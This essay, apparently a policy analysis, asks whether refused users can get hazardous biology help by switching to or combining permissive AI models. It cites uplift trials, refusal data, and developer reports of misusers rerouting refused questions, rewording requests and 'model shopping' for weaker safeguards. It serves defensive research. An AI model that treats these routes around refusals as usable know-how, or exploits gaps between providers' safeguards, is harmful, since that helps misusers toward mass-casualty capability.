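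Some of Peppin's co-authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and would benefit from lighter regulation. A more serious weakness is that the studies tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are far behind any model a determined user would choose now. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, also took part in all three studies that compared models with the internet.

### Novices at the computer

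Newer models help novices answer hard biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on problems from eight tests. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading models from 2025, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a likely range of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times the internet-only level.

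On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts working without AI scored 22.2%. These scores weaken the sceptics' claim that language models give people no more help than the internet does, at least for finding and combining information. AI helped on every test except one, in which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper.

However, the novices used the models rather badly. On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with access to it. In molecular biology, it scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for the novices. When participants with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A slightly more knowledgeable model might make little difference to such novices, because they already failed to use much of the knowledge in existing models.

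The study has clear limits. Only ten people did most of the question-and-answer tests, each working both with and without AI, and everyone knew which condition they were in. No one did any laboratory work.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did test novices in a laboratory. Joe Torres's remark about plausible but wrong answers came from this trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, run without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence modelling how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was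 harmless and is used by researchers to deliver genes. Participants received safety training but no protocols and no technical help from staff.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. The difference is too small to mean anything, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

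The researchers then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit is most likely. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Of those with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner.

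Several findings help explain why the models' high test scores led to so little practical benefit. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows what careful handling looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

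The trial was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But it was also harder, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined novice might work for much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

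The two novice studies used older models, but their results still bear on the weakest-link argument. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, while three of the main models in the studies, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, score between 143 and 147. A permissive model of 2026 is therefore probably at least as capable as those earlier closed models. Hong's participants also used models without classifiers, so their experience should resemble that of someone using a permissive model. Together, the studies support a reasonable first guess that such a model gives a novice a lot of help with written problems and a modest, uncertain amount in the laboratory.

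### A threshold or steady growth

How much the remaining gap matters depends on how danger increases with capability. AI help might be useful only up to a threshold, beyond which the remaining obstacles are materials, equipment and manual skill that a better chatbot can't supply. If so, the second premise of the weakest-link argument becomes true once permissive models pass that threshold, and stays true. Safeguards on the leading model would then only delay easy access to that level of help until permissive models could provide it too.

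Alternatively, danger might grow steadily with capability, as each new model makes fewer mistakes and does more of the work. The newest model would then always matter most. Permissive models would keep improving, but a user refused by the leading model would always get less capable help by switching to one of them.

Suppose the leading model's full help, c in the earlier formula, rises by 10 points a year and permissive models trail by six months. While growth is steady, the leading model stays 5 points ahead. If c levels off at 60, permissive models reach 60 six months after the leader and the difference disappears.

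The novice studies give some support to the idea of a threshold. Models that beat experts on written tests gave novices little benefit in the laboratory, and novices working at a computer left unused much of the information the models could provide. The strongest open and closed models of mid-2026 also have similar virology scores, between about 50% and 54%. If a novice's main problem is handling cells or recognising a bad answer, a difference of a couple of points on that test will hardly matter.

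Other findings point to steady growth. SecureBio reports that biology scores are still rising, and World-Class Bio shows that the best models were still making large gains in mid-2026. Some of the failures in Hong's trial came from the models' mistakes with DNA sequences, which a better model could avoid. The researchers mention newer tools, trained specifically for biology, that already make fewer such errors. Small gains in the laboratory might also mean that models were not yet good enough to help much, in which case a later model could suddenly make a large difference.

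The evidence fits a threshold better for knowledge, while it fits steady growth better for work that the model does itself. Someone who wants answers to practical virology questions would lose little by using a permissive model, so the second premise is largely true for that purpose. The premise is weaker for long design tasks carried out by an agent, where the leading models probably keep a real advantage. Trained scientists are more likely to want that kind of help and to be able to use it. SecureBio's specialists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift, although it still needed human judgement.

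Nobody has compared how much a leading model and a permissive one help novices in a laboratory. Researchers could give one group the best closed model with its safeguards off and another group the best permissive model from the same month. But Hong and colleagues struggled to detect a difference between having AI and having none, and the difference between two good models is probably much smaller, so such a trial would need far more than their 153 participants.

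## What it costs a refused user to switch models

A permissive model helps a refused user only if they can get to it, and the third premise of the weakest-link argument is that they can do so easily. For people who want hazardous help with biology, nobody seems to have measured the burden of switching, which is the term s in the formula for remaining help. But some parts of it have known prices, and researchers in other fields have measured what people do when someone blocks their first choice.

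### What a second model costs

The user first has to know that another model exists and might answer. In the two novice studies, Zhang and colleagues gave participants a single tool that connected to several leading models, and Hong and colleagues let theirs switch freely among the models of three developers. The studies therefore can't show how many people would look for a second model on their own. Anyone who follows technology news already knows of several, but someone who has only ever used one chatbot may assume that the others refuse the same things.

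Money is rarely an obstacle. CAISI lists DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro as $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. The heaviest user in the trial by Hong and colleagues used about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost less than $5 even if every token were charged at the output price. Services often charge again for the earlier conversation when the user asks a follow-up question, so the real bill could be several times higher and still be small.

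Those prices are for a model that runs on somebody else's computers. A private copy of a model this large needs expensive hardware, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on specialised data-centre chips in the cloud. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. Running a model properly also takes skill. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check that it had configured the model correctly. A beginner might not think to do this, and a badly configured model can still write fluent answers that are worse than they should be.

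After a refusal, the user may also worry that the developer has flagged their account and that a second service will do the same. A hosted model may leave records with its host. Running a private copy avoids this but requires hardware and much more skill.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal may prompt determined users to look elsewhere, because people easily recognise it as a safety measure. They think a plausible but misleading answer might deter these users better by wasting their effort. But it would also mislead any legitimate scientist whose question the model mistook for a dangerous one, and the strictest models already make this mistake with quite a few harmless questions.

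### Worse answers that a novice may not notice

A user who switches to a weaker model also gets worse answers, and a novice may not notice. Suppose someone who reads no Hungarian asks two translators to put a letter into Hungarian. Both translations look fine. The person can see that they differ but can't tell which one is wrong, and comparing them won't reveal a mistake that both contain.

A novice comparing two answers about biology is in much the same position, because a language model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can judge a model's output and ask precise follow-up questions. Novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to decide what to ask next. In the trial, participants with AI first requested laboratory materials sooner than those with only the internet, but they requested the correct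 materials at about the same rate.

Novices can't necessarily catch a weaker model's errors by checking its answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, presumably because the models knew more than they did. But the benefit of deferring depends on the model's accuracy, so a novice who switches to a weaker model takes on its errors.

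A failed experiment eventually shows that something is wrong, but a beginner may not know whether the problem is the instructions, the materials or their own technique. A trained scientist is more likely to spot a bad instruction before using it.

The loss of quality doesn't discourage a novice who can't see it from switching, but it still limits what they achieve afterwards. An expert is more likely to see the loss and be put off by it, but can also correct some of the errors.

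### Why a refusal stops one person and delays another

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble with safeguards. The researchers conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. However, all the models were in one tool, so a participant refused by one model could have tried another within seconds and might not have thought the refusal worth mentioning. Elsewhere, switching models can be harder, and how much harder depends on the person. The table below gives rough judgements for three kinds of user.

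| Cost | Impulsive user | Determined novice | Trained scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of an alternative | May not bother to look | Finds out with some reading | Probably knows already |
| Money | Small, but may be enough to put them off | Small compared with the whole project | Small compared with laboratory costs |
| Hardware and skill | Likely to stop them running a private copy | Can spend weeks learning, or use a host | May have colleagues or equipment, but biologists aren't always good with computers |
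| Worse answers | Unlikely to notice | May lose months to errors | Notices and corrects some of them |
| Fear of discovery | May be enough to stop them | Has time to weigh the risk | Could lose a career and access to a laboratory |

Switching models takes a user some time at the start, and more time later if the second model makes more mistakes. Suppose a determined novice with a year to spend needs a week to find a second model and learn to use it, which is about 2% of the time available. If the second model makes ten more mistakes than the first over the whole project, and each one wastes a week, the novice loses ten weeks, or about a fifth of the year. The numbers are made up, but they suggest that for a persistent person the ease of switching matters much less than the quality of the second model. An impulsive person may give up during the first week, before the second model's quality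 matters.

### Crime that moves and crime that stops

AI developers have recorded some moves between services, but criminologists have studied the same question for much longer. They call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere because it has become harder to commit. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situation in which it happens, for example by tightening security. Several evaluations looked for more than one kind of movement, which gave 572 tests. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the results by type of displacement.

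| Where the crime might move | Tests | Tests that found displacement | Tests that found a wider benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

A wider benefit, meaning that crime also fell where the project had not tried to prevent it, was about as common as displacement. The percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show how much crime moved. In 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison, the project tended to prevent more crime than moved to other places. Researchers may also have missed some displacement, because offenders can move to areas that supply no data or switch to crimes that people rarely report. Switching AI models is most like a change of method, which the evaluations tested for only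 49 times.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a project on the Kirkholt public housing estate that reduced burglaries across the whole estate, although only some houses received extra protection. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd attribute such wider benefits partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the extra risk extends. Someone refused by one chatbot might similarly assume that every chatbot would refuse, but they can check by asking another model, which is much less risky than trying another house's door.

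The overall figure of 26% is probably too low for determined users. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is more likely when offenders are highly motivated, know the alternatives and have them close at hand. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to other areas, and many gave up the trade because they had never been committed to it. Determined users, by contrast, are committed by definition, a second chatbot works much like the first, and permissive models were common in mid-2026.

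Blocking even highly motivated offenders reduces crime at least in the near term, because they need time to find new places or learn new methods. But if a determined user needs only a few days to switch models, one refusal provides little of this benefit.

### Restricting the means of suicide

Suicide researchers similarly ask whether people turn to another method when a government restricts access to one. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies and found that the answer depends on which method is restricted. In the higher-quality recent studies of pesticide bans, suicides by pesticide fell by about 28% to 61%, and suicides by all methods fell by 7% to 45%. The overall rate would not have fallen if everyone had switched to an equally deadly method.

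After suppliers made household gas less toxic, gas suicides fell, but suicides by other methods rose in eight of 13 countries, fell in two and did not change in three. One review found that where authorities put up barriers at sites used for jumping, deaths there fell by 86% while deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%. Steeg and colleagues say the fall offset the rise. Another review estimated a 46% rise at other sites, but its range ran from a 16% fall to more than a doubling, so the rise could have been chance. Steeg's team rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because they lacked a preregistered protocol or a list of excluded studies.

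*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* gives one reason why restriction can save lives. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and people are often discouraged when their preferred method isn't readily available. Restriction can also improve a person's chance of survival and recovery by leading them to a less lethal method or by delaying the attempt, which may give them time to get through the crisis. Little of this applies to someone who has spent months planning mass harm and may start again after a delay.

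The effect of switching suicide methods depends on how lethal the old and new methods are and how strongly the person intends to die, according to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*. After Sri Lanka restricted pesticides, deaths by another method rose, but by much less than poisoning deaths fell, and the overall suicide rate dropped markedly. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that restriction may be particularly effective when people can't easily substitute a similar method. For AI models, ease of substitution depends on the capability gap, so the comparison with suicide prevention offers little reassurance if the second model is nearly as good as the first.

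### Online communities that moved after a ban

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities on the discussion site Reddit that set up their own websites after Reddit took action against them. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who called themselves involuntary celibates, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The study compared each community in the 120 days before and the 120 days after Reddit's action.

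They fitted one trend to daily activity before the measure and another to activity after it, then estimated the drop between the two. Relative to their earlier averages, daily posts in the Trump community fell by 55% and daily active users by 65%, while daily posts in the Incels community fell by 73%. Both communities also gained fewer newcomers.

The totals in the researchers' data are less encouraging:

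| Community | People posting before | People posting after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Both communities lost more than half their members, yet those on the new sites wrote almost as much as the old membership had, or more. The totals differ from the estimated drops partly because the estimate for the Incels community measures a fall from a rising trend. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 may explain why activity in the Trump community later recovered.

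The researchers also tested whether the move had made individuals more active by matching 8,651 people in the Trump community and 286 in the Incels community who had kept the same username. These people had already been much more active on Reddit than the average member. After the move, they typically posted about 57% as much as before in the Trump community and 69% as much in the Incels community. The busiest quarter cut back the most, to around 25% of their earlier level, while the quietest quarter posted more. Some of this difference would have appeared without a ban, because unusually busy or quiet people tend to drift back towards their own average. Most people on the new sites had no match and may have behaved differently.

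The Trump community also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of the earlier average, then began to decline. Toxicity in the Incels community did not change significantly.

A forum is harder to replace than a chatbot because people go there for the other members. This suggests that people are more likely to give up after their community is banned than after an AI model refuses them. But the leaders of both communities organised the moves, and moderators of r/The_Donald advertised the new site to members in advance, which is help that a lone refused user doesn't have. However, the people who moved had been the more committed members on Reddit, and a user determined to cause mass harm is likely to be at least as committed.

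## Recorded cases of misusers moving between AI services

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports about people they have banned from ChatGPT and Claude. These reports offer some direct evidence of what misusers do when an AI service turns them away. Most of the cases involve hacking, fraud or campaigns to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In a few cases a refusal clearly led someone to another model. More often, the person was already using several services, or came back to the same one after a ban.

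### Moves that followed a refusal

The best-documented move was by Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu covertly collected answers from American models to train its own, and it wanted to copy their hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3. It first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American firm's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

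This is the "model shopping" that Marshall and colleagues described, although an AI company can compare models far more easily than a lone novice. One of Zhipu's two substitutes was an older Anthropic model, so a strict company's older models can be the next weak link. The account comes only from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

The other case of this kind was an influence campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had broadly followed the plan ChatGPT refused to work on.

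The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The user's wider operation ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines, so the staff may have used one of them to help plan the campaign, or they may have planned it themselves. The campaign achieved little. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and the videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

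Some users kept using the same model after it refused a request. A Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic found that when Claude refused, the operator settled for claims attributed to anonymous sources. In other cases the user reworded the request, sometimes successfully. Trying the same model again is easier than finding a new one, so users may often switch only after several failed attempts.

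### Biological cases

At least one biological case is on record. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had added a feature that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developer changed the platform to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and nobody has shown that anyone involved did.

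A refusal clearly caused this move. One developer found the second model and set it up for dozens of researchers, so switching took each of them almost no effort, even those who had never heard of that model.

A second researcher seems to have moved to a lower tier of Anthropic's own models. This person used Claude Sonnet 4 for weeks to plan potentially dangerous experiments, then switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Both models were permissive in SecureBio's test. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones, which gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It estimates that a more capable model would have provided substantially more uplift.

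If Anthropic is right, the safeguards reduced the help available but did not stop the work. However, Anthropic does not describe a stronger model refusing this researcher, who might have chosen the smaller models for another reason, such as price.

Neither firm's reports describe a would-be biological attacker who was refused by one model and went to another. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because very few people attempt such attacks and companies have published almost nothing on the subject. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons before September 2026. And if a refused attacker downloaded an open-weight model and ran it privately, no developer would see what happened next.

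### People who used several services anyway

By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding that the people it banned appeared to use more than one AI model, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The table lists cases in which people used another model, apparently without having been refused first.

| Who | Harm area | What the developer saw | Apparent reason for using another model | Reported by |
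|---|---|---|---|---|
| A China-based app studio | Fraud | Claude played fake people on dating apps, while other firms' models suggested replies and edited pictures | Different tasks | Anthropic |
| "Stop News", a Russian operation | Influence | ChatGPT wrote scripts and instructions for another firm's video tool | Video production | OpenAI |
| A Chinese-speaking phishing group | Hacking | ChatGPT drafted deceptive emails, and the group asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek | Automation, if it went ahead | OpenAI |
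| A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Surveillance | Claude helped to build a phone-monitoring system that runs on local models | Running the system on its own premises | Anthropic |
| A China-based defence researcher | Conventional weapons | Claude helped to build targeting software, which the researcher connected to a privately run model | Unclear | Anthropic |

Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas run by the dating studio in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio used each model for a separate job, as a business might buy its accounting and design software from different companies.

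These cases show that many misusers already know how to use a second service. Someone who already has another model running can turn to it much faster after a refusal than someone who still has to set one up. The cases are not evidence that safeguards pushed misusers to other models, because the misusers would probably have used those models even if Claude and ChatGPT had no safeguards.

### Returns after a ban

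People also come back to the service that banned them. The operator of the biology platform regained access to Claude within days and was developing the platform again within weeks. OpenAI disrupted Stop News in 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again in 2025. OpenAI writes that scam centres very often respond to a disruption by trying to restart. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and that it quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts when Anthropic banned them.

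It can be hard to tell whether a misuser has switched AI services or is using several at once. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same actor. OpenAI presented this as a striking example of how such actors can "hop between models". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) said this suggested that the actor was using both companies' tools. The evidence fits either reading, because the dates of the two reports show only when each company published its findings, and the actor could have started using Claude long before OpenAI's ban.

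The biology platform's repeated returns to Claude fit poorly with a simple version of the weakest-link argument. Claude refused some questions from the platform's customers, so the platform would have had little reason to keep going back if a permissive model were just as good. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking hacker similarly tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Both went to considerable trouble for a capable model from a strict firm, which suggests they thought it was enough better than the permissive alternatives to justify the effort, at least for some tasks.

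But Anthropic only sees people who still want to use Claude. Anyone who was satisfied with DeepSeek after one refusal from Claude would have had no reason to come back, and would not appear in Anthropic's report.

### Why the record is one-sided

The number of bans is much better known than what banned users did afterwards. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the firm banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail for a thorough analysis. About two-thirds of them had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. The analysis does not cover where the users went next, which Anthropic would usually have no way of knowing.

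When a developer learned of a move, it was generally because the user had kept using its model for something else. The Chinese influence operator returned to ChatGPT to have a report edited. Claude wrote much of the code that the biology platform used to send questions elsewhere. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade answers from the other American model. If these users had left completely, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably never have learned of the moves.

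The published cases show that people do move between services, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Suppose a firm refuses 100 people. Sixty give up, 35 leave for another service, and five use another service while keeping their old accounts. If the firm can trace only those five, it will find five moves when there were 40. Because all five traced cases involve a move, a reader might also conclude that refused people nearly always switch, when most gave up.

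The firms also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable and novel it found, and are not typical of misuse. Such a selection would probably not include an impulsive person who asked one dangerous question and then left.

People who switch services may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, so people who thought they were using Kimi were reading Claude's answers. During that time, someone who left Claude for Kimi after a refusal could have been sent back to Claude. Anthropic also found a fraudulent reseller that sold cheap access to "Claude" but supplied a different model.

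### Sharing information about banned users

When firms tell each other what they have seen, they can catch some misuse that they might otherwise miss or notice much later. In one case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. It removed the account and concluded that the campaign had not reached any real people.

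Anthropic also told other AI firms how the dating studio was using their models. OpenAI says Anthropic's public reporting allowed it to recognise the actor behind A2Z. It also says that it and Meta each shared information about scammers that contributed to further investigations and enforcement. It does not say how many accounts this affected or whether the scammers returned.

Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information about threats. Anthropic's case studies do not mention the Forum and usually refer only to "industry partners" or other AI labs, so they do not show how much the agreement contributes.

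The biology platform is a discouraging example of information sharing. Anthropic gave its findings to the affected AI firms and government authorities, and worked with partners to shut down the networks that had carried the platform's traffic, but the operator was back within days. Sharing may have made the operator's work slower or more expensive, but Anthropic does not report either effect.

A warning is also useful only if the firm that receives it is willing and able to act. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu of covertly copying its models, so it is unlikely to exchange sensitive information about users with them. A warning to other firms would not have stopped Mali's surveillance system either, because it ran on local models. Anthropic's ban kept the consultant from using Claude to develop the system further, but did not affect the finished version.

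## Using several models for one task

Some of the misusers that OpenAI and Anthropic banned had been using several AI services at once. The formula for remaining help counts only the most helpful model a user can reach, so it omits any extra help the user may get by combining models. Strengthening the safeguards on the weakest model may therefore not be enough, because the other models together could still give a good deal of help.

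### What one provider can judge

A provider can judge only the requests it receives. In medicine, two doctors may each prescribe a drug that is safe alone but harmful when taken with the other. Neither has been careless, because neither knows about the other prescription. Similarly, several AI providers may each give help they consider acceptable, although none would knowingly have given all of it.

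In the closest published case, a biology platform used another company's model for questions Claude would refuse. There was no evidence of harmful intent. The other company saw only part of what the platform's users were asking.

Even a single request is often hard to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, notes that most high-risk biology questions could serve either legitimate research or harm. It proposes training a model to make its answer safe, rather than to choose between full help and a flat refusal. On 620 questions related to biological risk, this approach made models more helpful without making them less safe, and their unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than before. But the provider still judges each answer without knowing what the user has obtained elsewhere.

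The other system may be a specialised AI tool for biologists rather than a chatbot, such as the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the different kinds of system as increasingly interconnected and warns that the capabilities of new or combined systems are difficult to anticipate. It cites an analysis of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, which found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

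Biological tools also have fewer safeguards than chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes refusal training and automated monitoring as common for language models but only theoretical for biological tools. It lists controlling a chatbot's access to such tools as an experimental safeguard, and notes that developers would struggle to define the permissible uses because there are so many.

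### Adding combinations to the formula

The formula needs only a small change to cover combinations. Let G be any group of one or more models. Let c(G) be how far the user gets with all the help that the group actually gives, after refusals, and let s(G) be the burden of reaching those models and fitting their answers together. The user's uplift is then:

U = max(b, max over groups of (c(G) − s(G))) − b

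As before, b is how far the user would get with the internet and books alone. A second model is worth using only if the help it adds outweighs the extra effort.

Suppose the baseline is 20 and models A and B both refuse many hazardous requests, so that either one alone takes the user to 40. Getting access to A subtracts nothing from U, and getting access to B subtracts 10. With A alone, U is 20. If the two models refuse different requests, using both might take the user to 55, which raises U to 25. If they refuse the same requests, adding B lowers U to 10, and the user does better with A alone. If a third model of similar quality answered everything, the user would have little reason to combine A and B.

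Combining the models' answers may be the largest part of the work for a novice, who often can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right.

### How much combining models adds in BioTIER

Marshall and colleagues used their refusal results to estimate how many of BioTIER's 398 hazardous questions a person could get answered by combining models. They counted a question as refused if a model declined it in at least seven of ten attempts, and as answered otherwise.

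| Models available | Questions answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 379 | 95.2% |
| Two permissive models | 384 | 96.5% |
| Six models | 388 | 97.5% |
| All 52 models | 388 | 97.5% |
| Four leading closed models, July 2026 | About 239 | About 60% |

Adding all 51 other models to DeepSeek-V3.1 gained answers to only nine more questions, with no further gain after the sixth model. The gain was small mainly because DeepSeek-V3.1 had already answered almost every question, leaving only 19. The other models answered nearly half of those, so the models didn't all refuse the same questions.

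Every model refused the remaining ten questions. Nine of these fall within the narrow band of information that the researchers would withhold from all general users. When they counted a question as refused only if a model declined it in all ten attempts, the number of questions that every model refused fell from ten to four.

The four closed models were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, all accessed on 2 July. Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to the combined total, because every question it answered was also answered by at least one of the other three. Adding Grok and Gemini to GPT-5.5 gave a 9.3% gain in questions answered. That is 37 questions if the percentage is of all 398, or about 20 if it is of GPT-5.5's own total. Either way, these two models added at least twice as many questions as 51 models had added to DeepSeek-V3.1.

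A rough calculation suggests that the four models' refusals overlapped more than they would by chance, but not completely. GPT-5.5, the most permissive of the four, answered about 48% of the time in July. The group would have answered about 48% of questions if the stricter models had refused everything GPT-5.5 refused, and about 75% if each model's refusals had been unrelated to the others'. It actually answered 60%. The comparison is inexact because it uses average refusal rates, while the combined total counts each question as either answered or refused.

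These results suggest that as long as one capable model answers nearly everything, combining models adds almost nothing, and the most urgent task is to strengthen that model's safeguards. If every permissive model became as strict as the four closed ones, the share of questions a person could get answered would fall from 97.5% to perhaps 60%, but a noticeable part of that remaining share would come from combining models.

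Combining models may already matter more than the first row of the table suggests, because DeepSeek-V3.1 is not the best permissive model. DeepSeek V4 Pro is newer and more capable, and it answered a little over 70% of the hazardous questions, so a user who wanted only the strongest permissive models would have more to gain from adding a second one. Marshall and colleagues analysed the full panel and the four closed models, so they did not measure this additional gain.

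### Separate answers and a whole task

BioTIER's combined total counts each question separately and equally, but the parts of a real task depend on one another. If one of the ten universally refused questions concerned a bottleneck, a person could have answers to the other 388 and still be stuck. Conversely, answers that look unremarkable separately could be more useful together than their number suggests. The analysis was not designed to measure either effect.

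Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a shared definition of dangerous biological content, as a minimum that every model should refuse. This would solve part of the problem, because people could no longer exploit differences between the models' refusals.

The drawback is that if the shared definition omits something dangerous, every model may answer questions about it. Marshall and colleagues warn about these shared blind spots and recommend varied testing and regular revision of the definition. At least one already exists. A single subject accounted for over 40% of the hazardous questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused, and most of the 52 models answered every question about it.

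Even a complete list of forbidden requests would not solve the original problem, because each provider would still judge requests without seeing the answers other providers had given. Strengthening the weakest model's safeguards is necessary, since otherwise a person can use that model. But it may not be enough, because acceptable answers from several providers could still add up to something none of them would have approved.

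### Judging an account over time

A provider can at least look beyond a single request. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then review them alongside the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. There are limits on how much user information these reviewers can see.

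A long series of questions about pathogens can look suspicious, but biological researchers ask such questions too. The Frontier Model Forum says it is difficult to define an abusive pattern without violating users' privacy or flagging harmless research. Anthropic has closed some scientists' accounts out of caution, although Common Dreams reports that the company had found no concrete case of a scientist trying to use Claude for malicious purposes.

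Mistakes are hard to avoid because real attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users who ask about biology, and ten of them intend harm. A monitoring system that catches 90% of harmful users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag nine harmful users and about 1,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. Human reviewers could clear many of the innocent users, but they would have to judge them by conversations that often look much like an attacker's.

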